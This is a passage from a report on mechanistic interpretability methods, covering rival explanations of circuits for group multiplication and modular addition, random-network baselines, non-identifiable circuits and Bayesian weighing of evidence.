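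In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup for permutations of five and six objects and arrived at a different algorithm. A subgroup is a set of permutations closed under multiplication, such as all those that leave object 1 where it is. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same permutation gives a coset, such as all the permutations that move the object in place 1 to place 5.

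In their account, each neuron checks whether the product belongs to one such coset. Suppose one permutation moves an object from place 1 to place $k$, and the next moves whatever is in place $m$ to place 5. Together they move an object from place 1 to place 5 only if $k=m$. A neuron can test this by addition:

| Place ($k$ or $m$) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of one input, for its value of $k$ | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
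| Contribution of the other input, for its value of $m$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The contributions cancel exactly when $k=m$. Any positive sum makes the neuron fire, and later layers can then exclude every permutation that moves an object from 1 to 5. A negative sum produces no activity, so the network needs further neurons, such as one with the signs reversed, to detect those cases. With such neurons for all 25 combinations of starting place and destination, the network can identify any of the 120 permutations by elimination.

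### What both accounts predicted

Stander and colleagues checked whether their own account also predicted their rivals' evidence, a step that process tracers recommend and circuit researchers seldom take. Their account predicted much of it. A function that is constant on the cosets of a suitable subgroup is automatically built from a few representations, so representations would appear in the weights under either account. The number of cosets that $ab$ and $c$ share also rises and falls with the trace, so the logits would look similar. Removing the important weights would ruin performance under any account that identified them correctly.

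The table combines their comparison with a later one from *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024).

| Finding | Representation account | Coset account |
|---|---|---|
| Weights concentrate on a few representations | Predicts it | Predicts it |
| Logits follow the traces | Predicts it | Predicts it |
| Removing the relevant weights ruins performance | Predicts it | Predicts it |
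| Each input's contribution to a neuron takes one value per coset | Does not predict it | Predicts it |
| Neurons for the same coset have similar output weights | Does not predict it | Predicts it |
| Each neuron uses a single representation | Predicts it | Explains it only in part |

The first three rows have likelihood ratios close to 1, although they include most of the original evidence and its most dramatic ablation. The fourth row separates the accounts far more. In 228 networks, more than 99% of neurons showed at least some concentration on cosets, and for most of them the variation within cosets was practically zero. In the fifth row, the output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%, compared with about zero for neurons that shared only a type of subgroup.

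The findings also conflicted directly. Stander and colleagues found no sign that the networks stored or multiplied matrices, except for the sign representation, where the "matrix" is a single number. Chughtai and colleagues had recovered the larger matrices from the hidden layer by choosing a suitable change of coordinates. Much like a probe, this method shows that the information is available, but not that the network obtained it by multiplying matrices.

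Stander and colleagues then tested the coset account with interventions. Swapping the weights for the two inputs reduced accuracy to 1%. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced it to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, as one would expect from the cancelling neurons. Performance improved when they let negative sums count as positive ones, a result they thought the representation account could not predict.

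Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group has only trivial subgroups, and a network cannot solve the task with cosets. Every intervention still changed performance in the same direction as before. Accuracy fell to about 4% after the swap, and letting negative sums count as positive reduced the loss from 0.071 to 0.0045. A network can therefore produce all of these results without using cosets, although the task is different, so the experiment doesn't measure how likely they would be if networks multiplied permutations by matrices. The swap was an especially weak test, since the order of two permutations matters and exchanging them should break any algorithm.

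### The account that included both

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$ and found structure that both earlier teams had missed. For the standard representation, there are five evenly spaced vectors that every matrix $\rho(x)$ merely shuffles among themselves. Each neuron belongs to a pair of these vectors, $b$ and $b'$, and for inputs $x$ and $y$ it computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left[b^\top\rho(x)\,a-a^\top\rho(y)\,b'\right]$$

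where $a$ is a vector that all the neurons share, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The term $b^\top\rho(x)a$ is a combination of entries from the matrix $\rho(x)$, which is why Chughtai and colleagues saw representations. As $\rho(x)$ only shuffles the five vectors, the term can take at most five values, which is why Stander and colleagues saw cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that, for one input to one neuron, having both properties is equivalent to having this structure.

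The new part is how the neurons combine. If every pair of vectors has its neuron and all the neurons share the same $a$, the score of a candidate $z$ depends only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which is how $z$ differs from the right answer. So a network of this kind that multiplies one pair of permutations correctly will multiply every pair correctly.

The account also explains why networks learn some representations more often than others. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to have no bias between the standard representation and another that also uses 4×4 matrices, but networks learned the standard one far more often. The smallest set of shuffled vectors has 5 members for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so their complete circuits need 25 and 100 neurons respectively. Across all the representations of $S_5$, the smaller this set is, the more often networks learn the representation.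 Wu and colleagues knew the frequencies beforehand, so this match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, but they did not choose the set sizes to fit the frequencies.

Their main test was to turn each explanation into a computer program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input pair. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then works out how far the real network could depart from it. With their own explanation, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and took about a third as long as checking every input pair. With the coset explanation, it guaranteed 0% for every network.

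This works like a smoking-gun test. A fast, tight guarantee would be hard to obtain from a wrong explanation, but Wu and colleagues concede that a poor guarantee is not strong evidence that an explanation is wrong, because whoever translates the informal account into a program may do so too pessimistically. Their own guarantee was also close to 0% for about half the networks, and when they inspected these, many lacked some of the neuron pairs or a single shared $a$. They claim to understand only about half the networks they trained, though all 100 have both properties that the earlier teams noticed.

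In Zaks's terms, which none of the three papers uses, the relation between the explanations depends on which claims one compares. The observations about single neurons were compatible, and the full explanation needed both, but the claims about whether the network multiplies matrices were mutually exclusive. The account by Wu and colleagues is inclusive because it extends what each earlier team observed. Much of the confusion came from treating the two earlier papers as mutually exclusive in all their claims.

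Lan and colleagues cite this dispute to argue that interpretability needs a system of audits, and they attribute the disagreement to differences in experimental method. Those differences seem only partly responsible, since all three teams used the same task and essentially the same network. The larger problem was that most of the evidence fitted both explanations. The question is still open for groups in general. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies which representations networks select and how they organise the matrices within them.

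### Clock and pizza

Two algorithms can give the same answers but imply different levels of confidence in them. Modular addition works like telling the time, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. Earlier work had found networks that place each number on a circle and add the angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the clock algorithm and proposed another, the pizza algorithm, in which the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the "slice" the midpoint falls in.

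Both algorithms make the right answer score highest, but the scores for a candidate $c$ have different formulas:

$$\text{clock: }\cos\bigl(\omega(a+b-c)\bigr)\qquad\text{pizza: }\left|\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\bigl(\omega(a+b-c)\bigr)$$

Here $\omega$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers on the circle, or a multiple of it. The extra factor in the pizza formula depends on how far apart the inputs are. On a 12-hour clock, 4 + 4 and 1 + 7 both make 8. The clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. The pizza algorithm gives it 1 for 4 + 4 but 0 for 1 + 7, because 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the circle and their midpoint is its centre. Real networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different spacings.

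Zhong and colleagues derived two measurements from these formulas. Distance irrelevance is low when the score of the right answer depends on the gap between the inputs, as in the pizza algorithm. Gradient symmetricity measures whether small changes to the two inputs affect the output in the same way. These effects differ in the clock algorithm because it multiplies the inputs together. The table gives the results for two networks that add modulo 59.

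| Measurement | Network with constant attention | Network with ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Zhong and colleagues' verdict | Pizza | Clock |

"The Clock and the Pizza" treats symmetric gradients as grounds for ruling out the clock, which makes asymmetry a hoop test for it, and treats strong dependence on distance as the decisive sign of pizza. Comparing only how well each formula fits the logits would have been easier to misread. For single circles isolated in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, but the clock formula still explained about 75%, which might have satisfied someone who had considered only the clock.

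The two algorithms were also not the only candidates. Among one-layer transformers that learned the task, only 34% placed the numbers on circles, and the share was lower in deeper ones. Zhong and colleagues left most of the other solutions for later study. Their measurements therefore sort only the networks that use circles into two types, and an investigator who assumed that every network must be one or the other would misclassify most of them.

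In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later argued that the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm. They downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the hidden layer's inputs one frequency at a time. In both networks, these inputs formed the flat disc expected under the pizza algorithm, with two dimensions explaining more than 99% of the variation. They found the same similarity across hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

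Part of their case assumes what is in dispute. Their theorem applies to neurons that add a wave for one input to a wave for the other, and under its conditions the clock cannot occur. The theorem is therefore evidence against the clock only if real neurons meet those conditions. Their paper offers evidence that real neurons do, and the discs are independent support. The original measurements still show that the two published networks score their answers differently, but it is now uncertain whether that difference amounts to two algorithms or two versions of one.

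Whether clock and pizza are rival explanations may depend on how abstract the description is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that clock and pizza networks both carry out one more general procedure, related to the Chinese remainder theorem, despite "low level differences". At that level, clock and pizza are two ways of implementing the same procedure, and they are rival explanations only of which values the hidden layer computes.

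### Arithmetic in language models

Accounts of how language models do ordinary arithmetic differ in a similar way, but they also concern different models. Nikankin and colleagues, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), attribute it to a collection of neurons that each apply a rough rule, such as favouring answers within a certain range. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), describe models that represent numbers along a helix and combine them with a version of the clock algorithm. Lindsey and colleagues found one path in Claude 3.5 Haiku that estimates the size of a sum and another that works out its last digit.

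Differences between models cannot fully explain why the accounts differ, because both studies of smaller open models included GPT-J. Haiku may still add differently from those models. The accounts may also overlap. A neuron that favours sums ending in 5 applies a rule about last digits, but its activity also repeats every ten numbers, as one turn of a helix would. Removing the part of such a neuron's activity that the helix fails to reproduce could distinguish the two accounts. If the removal causes errors, the helix is at best an incomplete explanation. If it doesn't, the rules may be another description of the same mechanism.

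### Choosing the experiment that separates them

These cases suggest a procedure for circuit research, though none of the papers sets it out in this form:

1. Name the rivals, including any that would produce the same outputs.
2. Work out what each predicts, and check whether they can both be true.
3. Find where the predictions differ most, and run that experiment first.

It is better to start with an experiment that clearly separates the favoured explanation from its rival, but researchers often start with the one their explanation is most likely to pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ablation has a 90% chance of succeeding under the favoured explanation and an 85% chance under its rival. Success multiplies the odds of the favoured explanation over its rival by less than 1.1. The favoured explanation is more likely to fail a second experiment, which has a 70% chance of succeeding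 under it and a 10% chance under the rival. But success there multiplies the odds by 7, and failure divides them by 3.

Two experiments would have been enough to change the argument over permutations early on. One tests whether neurons take a single value per coset, which only the coset account predicted. The other tests whether each neuron uses a single representation, which only the representation account fully predicted. Both came out positive. When two supposedly exclusive accounts each pass a test that the other does not explain, the most likely reason is that the correct explanation is not among those being considered.

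The table lists rival explanations that circuit claims commonly face. The author created it, drawing on the cases above and experiments from earlier in the report.

| Rival explanation | Where its predictions differ |
|---|---|
| The component relays a signal from elsewhere | The signal is already present earlier, and blocking the route from there removes it |
| It responds to something that accompanies the concept | Its response follows the companion when the two are separated |
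| A second route also produces the behaviour | The behaviour survives ablation of the circuit |
| The intervention simply disrupts the model | Equally large changes to unrelated components do similar damage |
| The patch works through a dormant route | The effect shrinks without the part of the patch that normally has no effect |
| The model memorised the answer | Replacing an intermediate step does not produce the matching new answer |
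| A different algorithm gives the same answers | Confidence or intermediate values vary differently across inputs |
| The two accounts describe one mechanism | No experiment separates them, and one can be derived from the other |

A single claim rarely has all of these rivals. Some rivals predict the same results for every standard experiment, so none of these experiments can distinguish them.

### When a new rival appears midway

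This procedure requires a list of rivals, which a young field may not have, as Olah and Jermyn objected. Process tracers often think of an explanation only after reading the documents. Under Fairfield and Charman's rule, the investigator then adds the new hypothesis to the list, reassigns prior probabilities, and works through all the evidence again, including what was collected before anyone had thought of that hypothesis.

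Zaks found it strange to start again from equal odds when some of the evidence already supports the leading hypothesis. Bennett and colleagues reply that evidence supports a hypothesis only against a particular rival. A finding with a probability of 0.6 under the leading hypothesis and 0.1 under its old rival favours the leader by 6 to 1. If the finding also has a probability of 0.6 under a new hypothesis, it favours neither that hypothesis nor the leader. The investigator should leave the finding out of the prior odds for the new pair, so as to count it only once.

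Stander and colleagues came close to following this rule when they reexamined the evidence for representations in light of the coset explanation. A new explanation has an advantage in such a review, because whoever proposes it usually knows the old findings and has shaped it to fit them. Bennett and colleagues recommend comparing simple hypotheses first and adding complicated ones only if the evidence suggests they would explain considerably more. Testing a new prediction is another safeguard. Wu and colleagues worked out their explanation by inspecting weights, then tested it by checking how much accuracy it could guarantee. Researchers can also rerun an old experiment on a network in which the original explanation is known to be false, as the same team did with addition modulo 53.

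## How often do the methods find a mechanism that is absent or not unique?

Passing a test supports a hypothesis strongly only if false hypotheses seldom pass it. Historians have to use general knowledge to estimate how often they do. They can't measure, for example, how often a Kaiser with no plan for war would talk belligerently to his generals. Circuit researchers can come close to measuring this for their own tests. They can build a network around a known circuit and check whether their methods find it, or give a network random weights and check whether the methods still find a mechanism. In very small networks, they can list every candidate explanation and count how many pass.

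The studies that measure this don't present their results in terms of process tracing, so treating those results as error rates for process tracing's tests is an interpretation.

### Networks with a known circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a good circuit into three strict statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random example of the task, the circuit should outperform the full model about half the time.
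- Independence: once the circuit has been ablated, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a useless path. To get useless paths for comparison, the researchers added random ones to the circuit.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers whose weights a compiler had generated from short programs, so the true circuits were known. One program reverses a sequence, and the other computes the share of tokens in a sequence that are "x". Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models: the indirect-object and induction circuits, a circuit that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, and one that predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

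| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits show that a true circuit can pass the tests. If none could, the failures would mean little. But there were only two compiled circuits, and a compiler produces much tidier networks than training does. If trained networks spread every task over many components, even the best possible description of a circuit might fail, and the tests would be too strong to be fair in Van Evera's sense. A pass is also hard to interpret, because the null hypothesis of the equivalence and independence tests is that the circuit is ideal, so a bad circuit may pass if the sample is small. Shi and colleagues acknowledge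 that they did not study how often this happens.

Shi and colleagues also compared the discovered circuits with 100 random ones, which is a much easier test to pass. The indirect-object and later-year circuits matched the model's behaviour better than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections, so they are clearly not arbitrary. But nobody had proposed a random circuit as a rival, and rivals closer to the discovered circuits did better. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the indirect-object circuit, and about 50% from the later-year circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

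Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared circuit-finding methods, rather than individual circuits, in their interpretability benchmark *MIB*. For ordinary models, they could only measure how closely the circuits matched the model's behaviour, averaged over many circuit sizes. They also trained one model to do the indirect-object task with a circuit they had chosen. For that model, they could measure how often a method ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random connection outside it, which should be about 0.5 for guessing.

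| Method | Known circuit found (higher is better) | Distance from GPT-2 Small's behaviour (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| A fast approximation of patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| A more refined approximation | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Patching each connection in turn gave the closest match to GPT-2 Small's behaviour on this task, but it did worse than guessing at finding the known circuit in a model that researchers had trained to contain one. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that connections measured one at a time may behave differently together. The approximations to patching also treat connections one at a time, so the second reason can't fully explain the result. One trained model is weak evidence against patching in general, but the result does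 show that a method can do well at matching behaviour and still fail to find the right connections. Most circuit papers can measure only how well the behaviour matches.

Sparse autoencoders, the networks that split activations into candidate features, face the same problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) generated artificial activations in a 100-dimensional space, each the sum of about 20 of 3,200 known directions, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, the best type recovered 99.9%, while another recovered only 3 of the 3,200 and still explained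 about two thirds of the variation. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

### Networks with nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that appeared to respond, because the researchers had run a very large number of comparisons without correcting for the false positives expected by chance.

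*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random ones. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, several directions in the activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual significance threshold, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

A standard correction for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations. The probe's result is harder to dismiss because its accuracy is real. Random layers scramble the words of a review but don't erase them, and words like "awful" are informative by themselves. The rival explanation is that the probe found information that was already in the input and only passed through the network.

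The paper proposes testing for this directly. Researchers apply the same method to $B$ randomized copies of the network and compute

$$\hat{p}=\frac{1+\text{number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network}}{B+1}$$

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below 0.05.

In a larger experiment with 1,000 reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of 100 randomized copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the randomized copies. A third experiment looked for the latitude and longitude of places in a small model, Pythia-160m. The vectors for the place names explained about 45% of the variation before any layer had processed them. Random layers lowered this to about 38%, and the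 last trained layers did clearly better than the random ones.

A trained BERT may still compute something about sentiment, since a real difference can fail to reach statistical significance, and the gap widened in the later layers. But the comparison with guessing made the evidence look far stronger than it was. Probes would have beaten guessing whether or not BERT had learned anything about sentiment, so their success has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

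Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found much the same with sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, some trained and others randomized in several ways, and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A separate language model described each feature based on texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the active words in other examples were marked correctly. This is a common way to score the interpretability of features.

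In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomized versions overlapped, though in the smallest models the randomized versions scored noticeably lower. As a control, the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, which destroys any consistent link between words and activations. The scores then fell almost to chance, so the method can give low scores when there is nothing to describe.

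Descriptions of a random network's features can be true. "This feature detects the word *river*" may accurately describe a feature that fires only on that word. The error is to conclude that the network learned something. Heap and colleagues found that measuring how widely a feature's activity is spread over different words better distinguishes trained from randomized models. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features became more abstract, but stayed low in randomized models.

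Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the model. In some baselines they fixed the features' directions at random, and in others they randomly fixed which inputs would activate each feature. They trained the rest of the autoencoder as usual. They report interpretability scores of 0.87 for these baselines and 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. The baselines also scored close to the fully trained autoencoders at detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and at making targeted edits to the model's answers (0.73 against 0.72).

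One of their baselines is only partly random. Each direction starts out random and can move during training as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stays at or above 0.8. It can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its starting point, because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any useful direction is nearly at right angles to a random one, so this baseline can learn a good deal. Its success is therefore weaker evidence against the metrics than the success of a version whose directions are fixed.

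### Four ways to go wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts failures like these into four kinds. Its authors' remedies appear in the last column in simplified form.

| Failure | What happens | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings, or is a chance match among many comparisons | Repeated runs and standard statistical corrections |
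| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | Reporting how badly it fits, and considering other kinds |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | More discriminating experiments, or a narrower range of permitted explanations |
| Mismatch | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | Comparison with a network that lacks the claimed mechanism |

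The random BERT combines estimation error, in the correlations, with mismatch, in the probe.

A network with entirely random weights is only one possible comparison, and it is sometimes too easy to beat. The paper also suggests randomizing a single block of layers, rotating the activations at random, shuffling the labels, or using a copy of the model from early in training. Each comparison tests a different rival explanation. Randomizing every layer but keeping the word vectors tests whether the information was already in those vectors. Using an early copy of the model tests whether the finding depends on later training. A method that beats a random network may still fail to distinguish between two plausible accounts of a trained one.

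### Counting the explanations that pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many accounts of a trained network can pass the same test. They used networks small enough for a computer to search thoroughly. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

The researchers tried both of the field's main strategies. The first finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then works out what its parts do. In this network, 85 different circuits computed XOR perfectly by themselves, and each had an average of about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of over 45,000 explanations. The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that match its intermediate steps under patching. The researchers tested only two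 algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Some untrained random networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations.

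These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit, and the first two differ only in the last gate. In one, the last neuron computes "not P", and in the other it computes "Q and not P", where P and Q are the neurons that feed into it.

| Inputs | P | Q | Not P | Q and not P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One of each | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
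| Both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never occurs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two readings agree on every input the network can receive, because they differ only when P and Q are both 0, and no input produces that state. A researcher could create it by patching in P from an input with one 1 and Q from an input with two 1s, then see which reading predicts the output. So at least some of this ambiguity comes from not having run the right experiment.

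Other readings in the list differ on what a neuron represents. In one, a first-layer neuron represents whether at least one input is 0, and in another, the same neuron represents whether both are. Both readings fit because, according to the published thresholds, the neuron's activity is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one is, and lowest when neither is. The activity roughly tracks the number of zeros, but the method permits only yes-or-no labels, so the three levels can be divided in two ways. A better explanation lies outside the set the researchers searched. This is therefore partly a case of misspecification, so a wider choice of labels would help more than a narrower one.

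The problem remains despite these two observations, because many of the 85 circuits contain different neurons. It also occurs outside toy logic gates. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

### When an explanation fits any network

The algorithm-first strategy is based on causal abstraction. An algorithm describes a network if each variable in the algorithm corresponds to part of the network's activity, and changing the variable has the same effect as changing that part. Researchers measure success by swapping values between inputs and counting how often the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Distributed alignment search, the method for finding directions to patch, uses this approach.

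The definition puts no limit on how complicated the correspondence may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task describes any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. No layer loses information, so that different inputs always produce different activations.
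3. Every output can be reached from every layer by choosing suitable activations.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If the activations at a layer identify the input exactly, an unlimited correspondence can act like a lookup table. It recovers which inputs the researcher has combined, works out what the algorithm would answer, and supplies activations that lead the network to give that answer, so the correspondence, not the network, implements the algorithm.

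The first four assumptions are fairly mild for language models, and the experiments suggest that even the fifth matters little in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested a simple algorithm for the indirect-object task, which records only whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. When an eight-layer network learned a flexible correspondence between the algorithm and the model, the algorithm matched randomly initialized Pythia models perfectly on held-out examples, even though these models cannot do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, the match stayed nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

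With linear correspondences, which most researchers use, the match became nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and it improved roughly in step with the model's performance. The test can therefore be almost worthless or quite informative, depending on which correspondences are permitted. The linear version is informative only if the model stores the relevant information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that models don't always do so. A researcher who permits more complicated correspondences may find information that the linear test misses, but has no principled way to decide how complicated they may be.

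The theorem shows that a perfect correspondence exists, but a search may still fail to learn it from a limited number of examples. On another task, one of the three algorithms the researchers tried matched only about half the time, even with their flexible method. They suspect the method wasn't flexible enough.

### Too little evidence or too many causes

More than one explanation can survive for two reasons. In underspecification, the evidence is too weak to decide among the explanations allowed. Sutter and colleagues' flexible correspondences are an extreme example, and probes often have a milder version. In overdetermination, the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small come close to this.

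A minimal example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has an input X that is either 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A researcher who ablates everything outside a proposed circuit will find that A alone and B alone are each perfectly faithful. Setting one component by hand helps, but preferring the smallest circuit doesn't, because the two circuits are the same size and play identical roles.

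| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction of "only A" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction of "only B" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction of "both" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the explanation with both components predicts every result. The completeness criterion that Wang and colleagues proposed for the indirect-object circuit would also have shown that the smaller circuits were incomplete.

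Social scientists have a related concept, equifinality, which means that different causal paths can lead to the same outcome. One government may fall because it lost a war and another because it ran out of money. Equifinality is mainly a reason not to assume that the path found in one case holds in the next. It doesn't make any single case ambiguous, and researchers commonly deal with it by tracing the process within each case.

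| Situation | What there is more than one of | Example in networks |
|---|---|---|
| Equifinality | Paths to the outcome, in different cases | Two networks trained on the same task learn different algorithms |
| Overdetermination | Sufficient causes in the same case | Two components each supply the answer |
| Underspecification | Accounts that fit the evidence about one case | A flexible correspondence matches several algorithms |

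Distinguishing these problems matters because they have different remedies. The remedy for equifinality is to study more networks, though this does not help determine what happens inside the first one. Overdetermination requires interventions that separate the causes, and underspecification requires a stricter limit on what counts as an explanation.

### Does there have to be only one explanation?

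Scientists routinely choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simpler or more unified one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) have developed such criteria for mechanistic interpretability. Simplicity helps against underspecification, since a preference for simple correspondences would rule out the eight-layer network used to match an algorithm to random models. It helps less with overdetermination, where preferring the smaller circuit would lead a researcher to leave out A or B when the network uses both. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

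A realist would object that the network does something definite, however many descriptions fit the evidence. In the example with two components, what happens involves both of them, so the existence of two minimal circuits shows only that a minimal circuit is a poor description of the mechanism. This seems right, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't dispute it. But a realist who claims to have found the true algorithm still needs evidence that rules out the others, so realism makes identifiability more important.

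On the pragmatic view, an explanation only has to let people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Physicists can use whichever they prefer, and researchers could do the same with two accounts of a circuit if both predicted the same result for every possible intervention.

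Explanations that survive testing usually agree only about the interventions that someone has tried. If an engineer accepts that only A produces an unwanted behaviour and disables A to stop it, the behaviour will continue when B also produces it. The explanation was perfectly faithful but failed to give control, which is the pragmatist's own standard. A pragmatist therefore has reason to care about rival explanations whenever they imply different actions. Claims of usefulness also need a random baseline.

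The most promising reply is to run richer experiments, and networks allow far more of them than history does. Adding a new kind of intervention can shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly but cannot enlarge it. In a small demonstration, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post in a series about choosing between circuits, exchanges values between two runs of a toy network, either inside a proposed circuit or in everything outside it. Several candidates had perfect scores when values were exchanged inside the circuit, and exchanging values outside it then favoured one set of neurons. Several versions of that circuit, with the same neurons but different connections, still had identical scores.

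In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) propose that each step of an algorithm should match the corresponding layers of the network, and that replacing those layers with the step should leave the output unchanged. The same should hold for the steps in combination, because small errors add up. Ten steps that are each wrong on 5% of inputs could, at worst, make the combination wrong on half of them. Palumbo and colleagues applied these standards to a network that does modular addition and to one that decides whether a logical formula can be true. They regard the standards as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. The XOR network supports this view, because thousands of different readings of it matched the neurons exactly at every step.

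Sometimes no available experiment will separate the explanations that remain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them in that case, not only the one the method returned. For the two-component network, a researcher who had run only the ablations would write that A or B alone is enough to produce the behaviour, and that the evidence doesn't show whether the network relies on one or both.

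## Can the weight of the evidence be put in numbers?

A researcher who can't rule out every explanation but one can still say how much more strongly the evidence supports the best explanation than its rivals. Process tracers usually do this in words, such as "strongly supports" or "casts doubt on", which two readers may interpret quite differently. Some political scientists want to use probabilities instead, but others think this only makes guesses look like measurements.

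### From likelihoods to decibels

The fullest instructions come from Fairfield and Charman. Their version of Bayesian process tracing has four steps:

1. Write down specific rival explanations, and assume that exactly one of them is true.
2. Give each a prior probability, meaning how credible it is before the new evidence.
3. Estimate how likely each finding would be under every explanation.
4. Multiply the prior odds between two explanations by the likelihood ratio of each finding in turn.

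Ideally, the priors would reflect everything the researcher already knows, but no one can write all of that down for a real case. Fairfield and Charman instead accept estimating the priors, making them equal, trying several sets, or reporting only the likelihood ratios so that readers can supply their own priors. But the researcher should assign the priors to named rivals. Fairfield and Charman criticise Bennett's analysis of why states have not used nuclear weapons since the Second World War, which compared three explanations: deterrence, a lack of military usefulness, and a taboo. He found them equally plausible at first glance, which would have meant a prior of one third for each, but he gave the taboo 40% and its negation 60%.

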